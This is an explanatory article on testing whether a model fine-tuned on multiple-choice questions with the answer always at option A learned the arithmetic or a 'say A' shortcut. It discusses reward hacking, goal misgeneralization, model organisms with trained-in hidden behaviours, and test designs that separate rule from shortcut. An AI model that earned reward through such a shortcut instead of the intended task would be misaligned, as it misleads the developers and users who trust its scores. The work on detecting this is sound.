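# Testing Whether a Fine-Tuned Model Learned the Rule or a Constant Answer

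## Background: how one dataset can teach two different rules

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, specific dataset. Companies and researchers use it to teach a model a particular task, and they usually judge the result by how often the model answers correctly. With some datasets, a perfect score is compatible with the model having learned something quite different from the task. Take a set of 1,000 multiple-choice arithmetic questions, of which this is one:

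> A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, then sells 50 rolls. How many rolls remain?
>
> A) 34  B) 84  C) 134  D) 24

The answer is 34, option A. (Forgetting the sale gives 84, adding the 50 gives 134, and a multiplication error gives 24.) Now suppose the correct answer is also A in the other 999 questions, perhaps because the spreadsheet listed the right answer before the three wrong ones and nobody shuffled them. A model can then score 100% either by multiplying and subtracting or by answering "A" without using the question.

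The *intended rule* is the way of getting from input to answer that the dataset's makers want the model to learn. Here, the rule is to work out the number and pick the option that shows it. A *shortcut* is a different rule that gives the same answers on the training data but fails when conditions change. "Say A" is a shortcut because it fails if somebody moves the 34 to option C, while the intended rule still works. A *confound* makes the shortcut possible. It is a feature that varies together with the correct answer in the training data, so that nobody can separate its effect from the rule's. In the baker's dataset, the confound is position, because the first of the four options is the correct one in all 1,000 questions. Proofreading would not help, since every answer in the file is right.

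### How fine-tuning uses the answers

A language model is first pre-trained on a vast body of general text. Google's glossary of generative AI describes fine-tuning as a second, task-specific pass that typically involves hundreds or thousands of examples. Both passes adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Because of pre-training, the model may well be able to multiply before it is fine-tuned on the baker's question.

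In the common form, supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with a *label*, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example. Training shifts the weights so that the label becomes more probable given the question. In the baker's dataset the label is the letter A every time, a *constant label*: a training target that is the same fixed option in every example. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is then

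−log p(A | question),

where p is the probability that the model gives to "A". Anything that raises this probability lowers the loss, whether the model gets there through the arithmetic or through a flat push towards one letter. A model that puts 99% on A for every question has a loss of about 0.01 in either case.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program called a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* contrasts this with training on fixed correct answers. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its models on mathematics, it gave them a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

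On the baker's dataset, rewarding correctness doesn't favour the model that does the sums. The correct number is always at A, so a model that answers "A" without doing the sums earns the same reward of 1 every time. If the options were shuffled, a blind guess would be correct only about one time in four. OpenAI advises developers to make tasks "guess-proof", for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, since a lucky guess can earn reward for bad reasoning.

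GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the signal depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If two of eight sampled answers choose A on the baker's question, each of the two scores about +1.7 and each of the other six about −0.6. An A that followed a correct calculation scores no higher than one that did not.

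LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning for the language model GPT-3. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and in reinforcement learning. That comparison measured loss and reward, so it doesn't show whether the two methods learn the same rule when several fit the data.

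### Four kinds of rule, and what a held-out test can rule out

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The network went by location, whereas people go by shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when location no longer indicated the class.

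Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. As Geirhos and colleagues note, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design keeps it from relying on location in this way. The same pictures would then have led to a different rule. When several rules fit the data equally well, which one is learned depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, the assumptions that come with its architecture and training procedure.

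Their taxonomy starts with all possible decision rules, meaning anything that assigns an output to each input, and narrows them down by which tests they pass. The table applies the taxonomy to both examples. The entries for the arithmetic set and the memorised pictures are invented to fit it.

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Data without the confound | Stars and moons | Arithmetic with the answer always at A |
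|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | say "star" at any white pixel | always say B |
| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | recall each training picture | recall the right number for each training question |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | go by location | always say A |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | go by shape | work out the sum |

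The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out set. The developer splits the data at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. Statisticians call the two parts *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., because each is a random draw from the same source. This is a good test for overfitting. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 arithmetic questions, a model that has only memorised the answers to the other 800 has no memorised answers for those 200, so its score drops.

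A model that always answers A scores 200 out of 200 on the held-out questions, because the correct number was at A throughout the file before it was split. Let f(x) be the intended rule's answer to question x, and let g(x) be the shortcut's answer, which is always A. For every question this source can produce, f(x) = g(x), so the two rules get the same score on any sample from it. Testing on 20,000 held-out questions instead of 200 would estimate that shared score more precisely, but it wouldn't show which rule the model learned.

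Developers who follow standard procedure can miss this problem. On OpenAI's platform, the developer sets aside part of the data for validation, and the system keeps the three saved versions of the model with the highest average reward on that part. If the validation questions come from the baker's file, a version that always says A can tie for the highest reward. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to get high scores "without actually being correct", and tells developers to inspect its behaviour on a representative set of prompts before they deploy it. That advice is sound when the grader is faulty, but here the high-scoring answers are correct. If the prompts are representative of the training file, a model that always says A gives the same answers as one that learned the rule.

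A dataset can have this problem even if nobody was careless in building it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed this. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that enlarging a dataset rarely removes the opportunity for such shortcuts, because large real-world datasets have systematic biases of their own.

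Telling the rules apart requires data that differ from the training set in the right respect, called *out-of-distribution* data. For the stars and moons, this means moving the shapes around. For the arithmetic set, it means shuffling the options, so that "say A" should score about 25% while the intended rule should still score 100%. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports this experiment on language models. Other ready-made diagnostics include training a model on only part of the input and editing test items slightly so that the right answer changes, but these suit datasets in which the label varies.

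### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known precedent from reinforcement learning, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video game levels where the only reward was a coin that always lay at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

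They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that under new conditions an agent keeps the capabilities it had in training but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead have shown a failure of capability, which they consider less dangerous because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents. "Goal" is a strong word for a tendency to answer A, but the structure is the same, and Mishra and colleagues present their training set as a language-model version of the coin example.

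The agent in the coin game failed because of its training levels, not its reward. Rewarding it for the coin was correct, just as 34 is the correct answer to the baker's question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which developers give the model an imperfect proxy for what they want, from goal misgeneralization, in which the model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. The coin game is a case of the second. Direct evidence comes from Langosco and colleagues, who found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

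*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. It proves that training under such ambiguity may result in goal misgeneralization. A model trained on a dataset that fits two rules can learn the wrong one but won't necessarily do so, so finding the confound in the data does not establish that the model took the shortcut.

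### Why AI safety researchers need to know which rule it was

Much of the evidence in AI safety comes from models that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned to behave in some way, to test whether an auditor can detect the behaviour or the model can describe it. For example, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a LoRA add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe its hidden behaviour, and scored the descriptions against a sentence stating that behaviour. One of their models switched to French whenever a prompt contained a certain marker, which anyone can confirm by reading its replies. For a model fine-tuned on the baker's dataset, reading its answers to the training questions isn't enough, because "I solve arithmetic problems" and "I always pick the first option" describe those answers equally well. Nobody can mark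 either statement as true or false until they find out which rule the model follows.

High reward in training does not show which rule a model learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Reinforcement learning on questions with one tag raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but cut its accuracy on the same questions with a different tag from 40% to zero. Anyone who looked only at the training questions would have seen the model improve. They built the model to fail this way, so the result does not show how often such failures happen by accident.

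## What a constant label leaves undetermined

The intended rule f and the constant rule g both answer A on all 1,000 of the baker's training questions, so both have zero training error.

Entropy puts a number on what is missing. It measures how much an observer learns, on average, from seeing one label:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Shuffling the options makes each of the four letters correct a quarter of the time, so the label's entropy is 2 bits per question. If the label is always A, its entropy is 0. A label can't carry more information about any feature of the input than its own entropy, so a constant label carries none about the right number, the length of the question, the baker's trade or any other feature. Labels that vary are evidence against constant rules. "Say A" would fit ten shuffled questions with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million, but it fits all 1,000 questions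 in the baker's file.

The inputs in the baker's file still differ from one another, though, and the correct text is always in slot A. A second file could contain the same questions with the options shuffled and every label left at A. The two files would have identical labels, but in the second the intended rule would disagree with about three labels in four, so it clearly could not be the rule behind them. In the baker's file, the intended rule matches every label because the correct option is always in slot A.

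The questions and labels together do exclude some rules. For example, "pick the largest number" fails on the baker's question, where the largest number is 134, which is option C, and the label is A. But every rule that outputs A on all 1,000 questions remains, and there are far more than two of these. One is "work out the sum if it takes one step, otherwise say A", and another is "say A to arithmetic and answer history questions properly". Geirhos and colleagues remark that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently", and a constant label is about the worst case of this that one can build while keeping every answer correct.

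### Four kinds of constancy

"The answer is always the same" can mean several things, and they need different remedies.

| What stays the same | Example | Does shuffling the options under fixed letters cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | the correct option always carries the letter A, wherever it stands in the list | yes |
| The list position | the correct option always comes first, whatever its letter | yes |
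| The word or class | every loan application gets "approve", or every statement gets "True" | no |
| The concept | the answer is always the riskier of two bets, sometimes under A and sometimes under B | no, the letters already vary |

In the baker's dataset, the first option is always called A, so letter and position coincide. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately in tests of language models that pick an option in a single step, without written reasoning. When the options stayed in place but swapped letters, Gemma 4 12B changed 9.1% of its answers and Qwen3-8B changed 14.0%. When the options moved but kept their letters, the models changed 12.0% and 22.7% of their answers, respectively. These models had not trained on a constant label, so the results don't predict whether a model that had would learn the letter or the position. But they show that "say A" and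 "say the first one" are different habits. A list lettered C, B, A, D would distinguish them, because its first option is not A.

If the correct answer is always "approve", shuffling it between options A and B doesn't help, because "always approve" still fits every example. The developer also needs to include applications that should be rejected. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case on three sizes of the Llama model, using questions about a document where the target response in part of the training set was "no answer". With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy was 46.5% when 10% of the training examples followed the pattern and 10.8% when 90% did. So even a nearly constant answer can greatly reduce accuracy, at least in this setting. With direct preference optimization, which trains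 on pairs of better and worse responses, accuracy on the same data fell much less, from a lower starting point of 30.9% to 28.4%.

A constant label is hardest to identify when it always refers to the same concept. Suppose the choice is between $90 for certain and a 50% chance of $200, and the label is always the gamble, which appears under A half the time and under B the other half. The label's entropy is 1 bit, and "say A" fails on half the data. But the gamble also has the higher variance, the larger number, the longer text and the higher expected value ($100 against $90). If that is true of every pair in the file, then "pick the risky one", "pick the one with the biggest number" and "pick the longest one" all fit perfectly. Shuffling the order of the options can't separate these rules, because each property moves with the option's text. Separating them requires different pairs, such as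 $300 for certain against the same gamble, where the safe option has the biggest number. This matters for datasets of risky choices that researchers have used to test whether a model can describe its own tendencies.

### Imbalanced labels, partial cues and old preferences

Three more familiar problems resemble a constant label, and the usual remedies were made for them.

With *class imbalance*, some labels are much more common than others but all of them occur. If A is correct in 900 of 1,000 questions, "say A" scores 90% and gets the other 100 wrong. Evaluators can then compare a model with the best constant answer. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) does this for a set of tasks about ageing. On a task where the model chooses between participants, the best constant scored 51.5% and two set-ups of a language model scored 60.2% and 58.6%. The two set-ups gave the constant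 answer at very different rates, 19.7% and 58.3% respectively. This comparison is useful because a model can score higher than the best constant. That is impossible on the baker's data, where the best constant scores 100%.

A *partial cue* predicts the answer in some of the examples but not all. In another experiment, Shuieh and colleagues restricted the correct answers to arithmetic problems to the range from 1 to 5 in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary problems was 53.8% in the 10% condition and, unexpectedly, 64.3% in the 90% condition. Their other cues also had mixed effects. We can't infer from these results what a perfect cue would do, because even at 90% the exceptions provide some evidence against the shortcut.

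Finally, a model may have a *position preference* before fine-tuning. Teng and colleagues found that shuffling the options once changed 20.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.9% of Gemma 4 12B's. Fine-tuning on shuffled orders reduced the share of changed answers to about 6% after three passes through the data. A model that picks A in 35% of test questions after training on the baker's file may therefore have picked it in 32% before, in which case the training added only three percentage points.

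### Why training favours the constant answer

Although both rules fit the baker's data equally well, the loss function gives a reason to expect the constant.

A model's last layer gives each option a score, or *logit*. Write z(k) for the logit of option k. The model turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j). (Real models choose among thousands of possible tokens, but four will do for the arithmetic.) When the label is A, the cross-entropy loss is

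−log p(A) = −z(A) + log Σⱼ exp z(j),

and its derivatives are

∂loss/∂z(A) = p(A) − 1, and ∂loss/∂z(k) = p(k) for every other option k.

Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit of A in proportion to 1 − p(A) and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes this difference between prediction and label as a force on the model's output that weakens as the model gets an example right.

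In the baker's data, p(A) − 1 is negative in every example, so the push on A's logit is always upward. In shuffled data, A is the wrong answer three times out of four, and the push is downward in those cases. The table shows the total push on A's logit over four questions, for a model that guesses and for one that puts 97% on the correct option and 1% on each of the others.

| Probability on the correct option | Correct option at A four times | Correct option once at each letter |
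|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 × 0.75 = +3.00 | 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 |
| 97% | 4 × 0.03 = +0.12 | 0.03 − 3 × 0.01 = 0 |

The cancellation is exact here because the wrong options share the remaining probability equally. In general, the average push on A is the share of labels that are A minus the average probability the model gives A. This follows from a dataset-wide average that *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives for fine-tuning. In shuffled data the share is 0.25, so the push is negative when the model gives A more than that on average. In the baker's data the share is 1, so the push continues until the model gives A all the probability on every question.

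But training changes the logits only through the weights. Suppose two weights contribute to the logits: b, a flat bonus for option A on every question, and w, a bonus for whichever option shows the number the model calculated. If the model gets 34 on the baker's question, training pushes b and w up equally, by 1 − p(A). If it leaves out the sale and gets 84, training still pushes b up but pushes w down, because w favoured option B. When A is always correct, b always favours the correct option, whereas w does so only when the model does the sum correctly. If the options are shuffled, the pushes on b cancel but those on w don't, so training strengthens w instead.

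A real network has many more than two such numbers, but there is evidence that networks learn the shared part of a task first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple class of networks (deep linear networks with bias terms) starts by learning the best single answer to give regardless of the input. This happens because the strongest pattern in the data is what all the examples have in common. They also observed this early learning in convolutional networks that classified images, and in people who practised a similar task for three days.

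In those experiments the labels varied, so the constant answer still produced errors, and the networks went on to learn the real task. With a constant label, the best constant answer produces no errors, so a learner that starts there has nothing left to correct. However, the networks in this study were trained from scratch, so the result is suggestive at most for a language model that can already do arithmetic.

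### The same push under GRPO

GRPO compares sampled answers with one another instead of with a label, so its arithmetic is different. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update exactly for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of the G sampled answers to a question are correct, the update is

g = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the correct samples more likely, and s₋ is the same for the incorrect ones. With eight samples, the factor in front is 0.43 if two are correct, 0.50 if four are, 0.33 if seven are, and 0 if all eight are. (The derivation covers the first step on fresh samples and sets aside clipping, which limits the size of an update, and the KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point.)

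In the baker's file, every correct sample ends in A and every incorrect one ends in another letter, so s₊ − s₋ includes a push towards A on every question that has both correct and incorrect samples. If the options are shuffled, the favoured letter changes from question to question and these pushes largely cancel, as they did under cross-entropy.

If all the sampled answers to a question are right, their rewards do not change the model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this also holds for the clipped version of GRPO, where equal rewards within a group leave only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the KL penalty dominated the update.

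If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that its G samples are all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight samples, that chance is 10% for a model that guesses among four options and 78% for one that is right 97% of the time. If s₊ − s₋ has length 1, the average push over all possible groups is about 0.38 for the guessing model and 0.07 for the more accurate one.

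Both derivations lead to the prediction that constant-label training pushes a model less towards the constant answer if the model is already good at the task. In the examples above, the push differs by a factor of 25 under cross-entropy and about 5 under GRPO with eight samples. This prediction is about the size of the push at the start of training, and we can't infer from it with certainty where a model ends up.

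It is tentative for several reasons. A small push can add up over many steps. Few models are good at every problem, either. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that, with eight samples, 56% of the problems would still give a push. The relevant accuracy is also the model's accuracy in the format used for training. Mishra and colleagues first trained the model to give only a letter, then to answer before reasoning. A model that needs to write out its working will miss many questions in those stages, however well it does later. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1-8B still fell from 82% accuracy to 31%. Mishra and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting, so even a group of eight right answers could produce an update if one of them had its tags wrong.

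Reward also can't correct the shortcut once the model has learned it. A model that always answers A gets all eight samples right on every question in the baker's file, so there is no reward-driven update that could bring the arithmetic back.

### Does a model have any reason to drop a skill it has?

One might object that this argument goes too far, because the model could multiply before fine-tuning and multiplication gives the right answer on every example in the baker's data, so nothing in that data would train the model to stop multiplying.

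The loss doesn't penalise the arithmetic, but a model that can still do the arithmetic can answer wrongly if training adds a large enough fixed bonus to A. Suppose the arithmetic adds 3.5 to the logit of the correct option and the other three options stay at 0, so the model gives the correct option with 92% probability. Training then adds 5 to the logit of A on every question. When A is correct, as it is in the training questions, its logit is 8.5 and the model answers A with more than 99.9% probability. When the correct number is moved to C, the arithmetic still adds 3.5 to the logit of C, but A has a logit of 5, so the model answers A with 81% probability and C with 18%.

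Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss at the current weights, and at 92% the bonus can still lower it further. It doesn't evaluate whether a skill is worth keeping, so "reason" is a misleading word here.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside models for this kind of override. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b in strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so counting the a's and adding one always gave the right answer. Models that had seen little b-counting before fine-tuning did well only on strings with this regularity, and their accuracy at counting a's collapsed. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from their internal activations. When the fine-tuning had used a small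 learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old performance. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a *wrapper* around the old capability.

These were tiny models on artificial tasks, and their shortcut used the old skill, whereas always answering A bypasses it. But Mishra and colleagues give a similar-looking example from a language model. After training with the correct answer always at A, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much more one juice box cost than another. It calculated the prices as $11 and $9 and the difference as $2, which was option D, but then answered A.

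The objection still holds to some degree, depending on how much probability the arithmetic already gives the correct option. If it gives 99.9%, a flat bonus can reduce the loss very little, and the bonus may never grow large enough to outweigh the arithmetic.

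## Test sets that make the rule and the shortcut disagree

A *conflict item* is a test question on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. Only conflict items can show whether the bonus on A outweighs the arithmetic. Moving the correct answer, 34, from option A to another option turns the baker's question into a conflict item.

A question's correct option is its *gold option*, and the test builder decides where to put it. The table shows how a model that always does the sum correctly and a model that always outputs A would answer in the usual designs.

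| Test | Model that works out the sum | Model that always says A |
|---|---|---|
| Gold option in random positions | 100% correct, A on about 25% | about 25% correct, A on 100% |
| Each question four times, with the gold option at A, B, C and D | right in all four versions | right in one version of the four |
| Conflict items only | 100% correct, never A | 0% correct, always A |
| Same text, two options swapped | choice follows the text | choice stays at A |
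| No options (free response) | gives the right number | the shortcut doesn't apply |
| Options renamed 1 to 4 | picks the right number | picks 1 if it learned the position, hard to predict if it learned the letter |
| Questions from another subject | about as accurate as before fine-tuning | A on 100%, if the habit carries over |

Real models fall between these columns, so the tester mostly has to interpret intermediate results, which requires a comparison model. The best one is the *unconfounded arm*, a second training run on the same questions with the gold option's position shuffled. The run with the gold option always at A is the *confounded arm*. If both arms fail a test in the same way, the constant label didn't cause the failure.

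### What each design can tell apart

Shuffling the position of the gold option is the easiest design. Mishra and colleagues did this with 135 held-out problems. The gold option still lands on A in about a quarter of them, where the rule and the shortcut agree, which leaves only about 101 conflict items. A score near 25% is also ambiguous, because a model that always answers A and a model that has forgotten its arithmetic and guesses would both get it. The *option-A rate*, the share of test questions on which the model picks option A whether or not it is correct, distinguishes them. It is about 25% for the model that guesses and 100% for the model that always answers A.

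With a single shuffle, the questions whose gold option lands at A may happen to be the easy ones. Asking every question once with the gold option in each position removes this element of chance but takes four times as many queries. One way is to rotate the list so that every option appears in every position once. Another is to swap the gold option with whichever option is in the target position, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) did with questions about teaching. Rotation is cleaner because the wrong options also appear in every position equally often, so a model's preference for one particular wrong number can't be mistaken for a preference for a letter.

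Asking all four versions also allows a test that needs no assumption about which positions the model prefers. If a model ignores what the options say and picks each position j with some probability q(j), its accuracy with the gold option at position j is q(j), so the four accuracies add up to 1, however uneven these probabilities are. For a model that is always right, they add up to 4. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used this test on 400 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges to find out whether the options gave the answer away. Models saw the options but not the question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the answer at A and 65% with the answer at D, and its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it was using what the options said as well as their positions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 2.01, with hardly any preference for a position.

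A set made up only of conflict items leaves out questions on which the rule and the shortcut agree. The natural measure is the *shortcut rate*, the share of conflict items that the model answers with the shortcut. But A is never correct in such a set, so a model can do better just by avoiding A. Some models do avoid it, such as Ministral 8B, which picked A on 2% of Ovcharov's items when the question was hidden. A model that never picks A and guesses among the other three options scores 33% on conflict items, with a shortcut rate of zero. A developer who had retrained a model to remove the constant answer could mistake this overcorrection for success.

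Swapping the order of two options while keeping their text fixed is useful when a question has no correct answer, as with a preference. Mishra and colleagues asked their models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. One always-A model chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. If they had tested only with killing as option A, the result would have looked like a change in the model's values.

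Free response removes the cue. The tester deletes the four options and asks how many rolls remain. A model that answers 34 can still do the sum, but this doesn't show that it does so when it has options to choose from. To check that, the tester also gives the model a conflict item in which 34 is at C. If the model writes 34 without options but picks A on the conflict item, it still has the skill but doesn't use it when given options.

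A test set can also remove the content that distinguishes the options. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) gave a small decision model called Laya lists of options with identical descriptions, so any preference had to come from an option's position or name. With 12 options, the most favoured position got 18% of the probability and the least favoured got 4%. After fine-tuning on shuffled options, reordering changed the answer on 7.2% of realistic questions, down from 25.8%, but with identical descriptions the most favoured position still got 2.2 times as much probability as the least favoured. A shortcut can therefore survive fine-tuning, and a test on clear questions will miss it because the content outweighs it.

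Questions from another subject show how far the habit extends, and only they can expose a rule such as "say A to arithmetic and answer history questions properly". Mishra and colleagues used 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, with ten from each of five subjects. Accuracy is hard to interpret here because a model may not know any formal logic. The option-A rate is easier, but only when compared with the same model's rate without constant-label training. Llama 3.1 8B had no such training, yet it picked A on 92% of Ovcharov's items when it couldn't see the question.

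A new subject also changes the questions' vocabulary, length and difficulty, so the test doesn't show what the habit depends on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) uses a narrower criterion: if the correct answer depends on only part of the input, changing the rest shouldn't change the model's answer. Moving the options meets this criterion, and so would moving the baker's question into a different prompt template.

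### Telling the letter from the position

Most of the tests above leave the letter A tied to the first position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a system that answers questions about research papers. Over 50 questions, the system picked A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It may have preferred the letter D or the last position, and a single ordering can't show which. *PageRecall* repeats the questions with the answer texts rearranged under fixed letters and takes a majority vote. This can dilute the preference, but it can't show whether the letter or the position caused it, because D is always last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* acknowledges the same limit in its own design, in which some models avoided D.

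Separating them requires moving one while holding the other still, as Teng and colleagues did. They repeated the test after fine-tuning their two models on 9,100 questions, each in a fresh random order. The table shows the shares of answers that changed before and after fine-tuning. The "after" figures for moving the options are from three passes through the data.

| What moves | Gemma 4 12B before | after | Qwen3-8B before | after |
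|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only (options stay in place) | 9.1% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| Positions only (options keep their letters) | 12.0% | 8.4% | 22.7% | 6.8% |
| Both together (ordinary shuffle) | 11.9% | 5.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

An answer's position affected both models more than its letter did, both before and after training on shuffled orders. That training reduced both effects but eliminated neither, so even a model trained without the confound will still be somewhat sensitive to order.

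After training, moving only the options' positions changed more answers than moving both their positions and their letters. That is odd if letter and position are separate sources of error. A likely explanation is that the models had trained only on lists that run A, B, C, D, while options that keep their letters when they move produce lists that run C, B, A, D. Some of the changed answers may be a reaction to the unfamiliar format, so anyone who uses such lists on a confounded arm should also show them to the unconfounded arm.

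With four options, a single question can keep all the candidates apart. Suppose the baker's options appear in this order:

> C) 84  A) 134  D) 34  B) 24

A model that does the sum answers D. One that learned the letter answers A, and one that learned the position answers C, which is listed first. None of the three would answer B, so the rate of B answers roughly indicates how many of the other answers are ordinary mistakes.

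Renaming the options also separates the effect of position from that of the letter. In Ovcharov's test, Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option in 9.2% of cases with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so its avoidance of the first position did not depend on the letter A. The names mattered more for the last option, which it picked in 42% of cases with Latin letters, 48% with Cyrillic letters and 31% with digits.

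Khan and L found that a model can lose most of its preference for certain positions while keeping much of its preference for certain names. In their test with identical options, they also assigned the names to positions at random so that they could measure the two preferences separately. They then retrained Laya with a layout that gives every option the same starting position. With 12 options, the preference for positions fell from 0.216 to 0.020, where 0 means no preference, but the preference for names fell only from 0.125 to 0.062. Laya scores each option separately instead of writing a letter, so these numbers may not carry over to ordinary language models.

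Position tends to matter more than the letter in ordinary models, which is a reason to suspect that a model that appears to have learned "say A" has often learned "say the first one". Only a test on the confounded arm can settle that.

### Which numbers to report

The most useful step is to split accuracy by the position of the gold option, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors depend on position. A model that always answers A gets 100% where the gold option is at A and 0% everywhere else, while a model that is merely bad at arithmetic gets about the same score in all four positions.

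If the gold option doesn't appear equally often in each position, 25% is the wrong baseline for overall accuracy. Ovcharov instead calculates the accuracy each model would get from its letter preferences alone, by multiplying the share of answers it gives to each letter by the share of questions with the gold option there, and adding the four products. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, clearly above 25%. But it picked A on 92% of the items, and A was the gold option on 29% of all items, so its letter preferences alone would have given it 28.7%.

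Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) deliberately train a behaviour into a model to test methods of detecting it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, they define r as the share of prompts with a certain trigger on which the model gives the target output, and r_c as the same share for prompts without the trigger. They warn that a high r isn't sufficient, because the model may have learned to give the target output whether or not the trigger is present.

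In one experiment, the trigger was a young patient and the target output was the most aggressive treatment available. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose that treatment in 30% of cases with the trigger and 23% of cases without it. A trained model passed only if it chose the treatment in at least 60% of cases with the trigger (r) and at most 30% of cases without it (r_c), and just 43 of 279 models met both thresholds. Requiring an r_c of zero would be wrong, because the aggressive treatment was correct in about a quarter of the cases without the trigger. Similarly, a perfect model picks A on 25% of shuffled questions, because A is the correct answer that often.

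For the baker's dataset, the target output is "A", and the tester has to guess the trigger. If the trigger is arithmetic, r is the option-A rate on arithmetic questions and r_c is the rate on other questions. Both rates are near 100% if the model answers A to everything, but if only arithmetic triggers that answer, r is near 100% and r_c is near 25%. The trigger could also be the wording of the training prompt or the presence of exactly four options, and each of these needs its own r_c because a low r_c for one candidate can't be used to judge the others.

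Wang and colleagues made the target output correct in half of the training cases with the trigger. They reasoned that if it were always correct, the model would answer correctly and never learn the trigger. The baker's dataset has the structure they avoided, and Mishra and colleagues found that models trained on such data often learn the shortcut. So it isn't safe to assume that a model will prefer the correct rule whenever that rule is enough to fit the training data.

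### What a mixture of the two rules looks like

Suppose a model gives A to a share s of the questions, whatever they say, and handles the rest as the unconfounded arm would, with accuracy c and option-A rate a. With k positions and the gold option equally often in each, A is correct by luck in 1/k of the questions that get A regardless. This gives

accuracy = s/k + (1 − s)c, and option-A rate = s + (1 − s)a.

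Suppose the model answers A by default on a share s of the questions and works out the rest with accuracy c. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)c on questions where the correct option is A, and (1 − s)c on the others, where every default answer is wrong.

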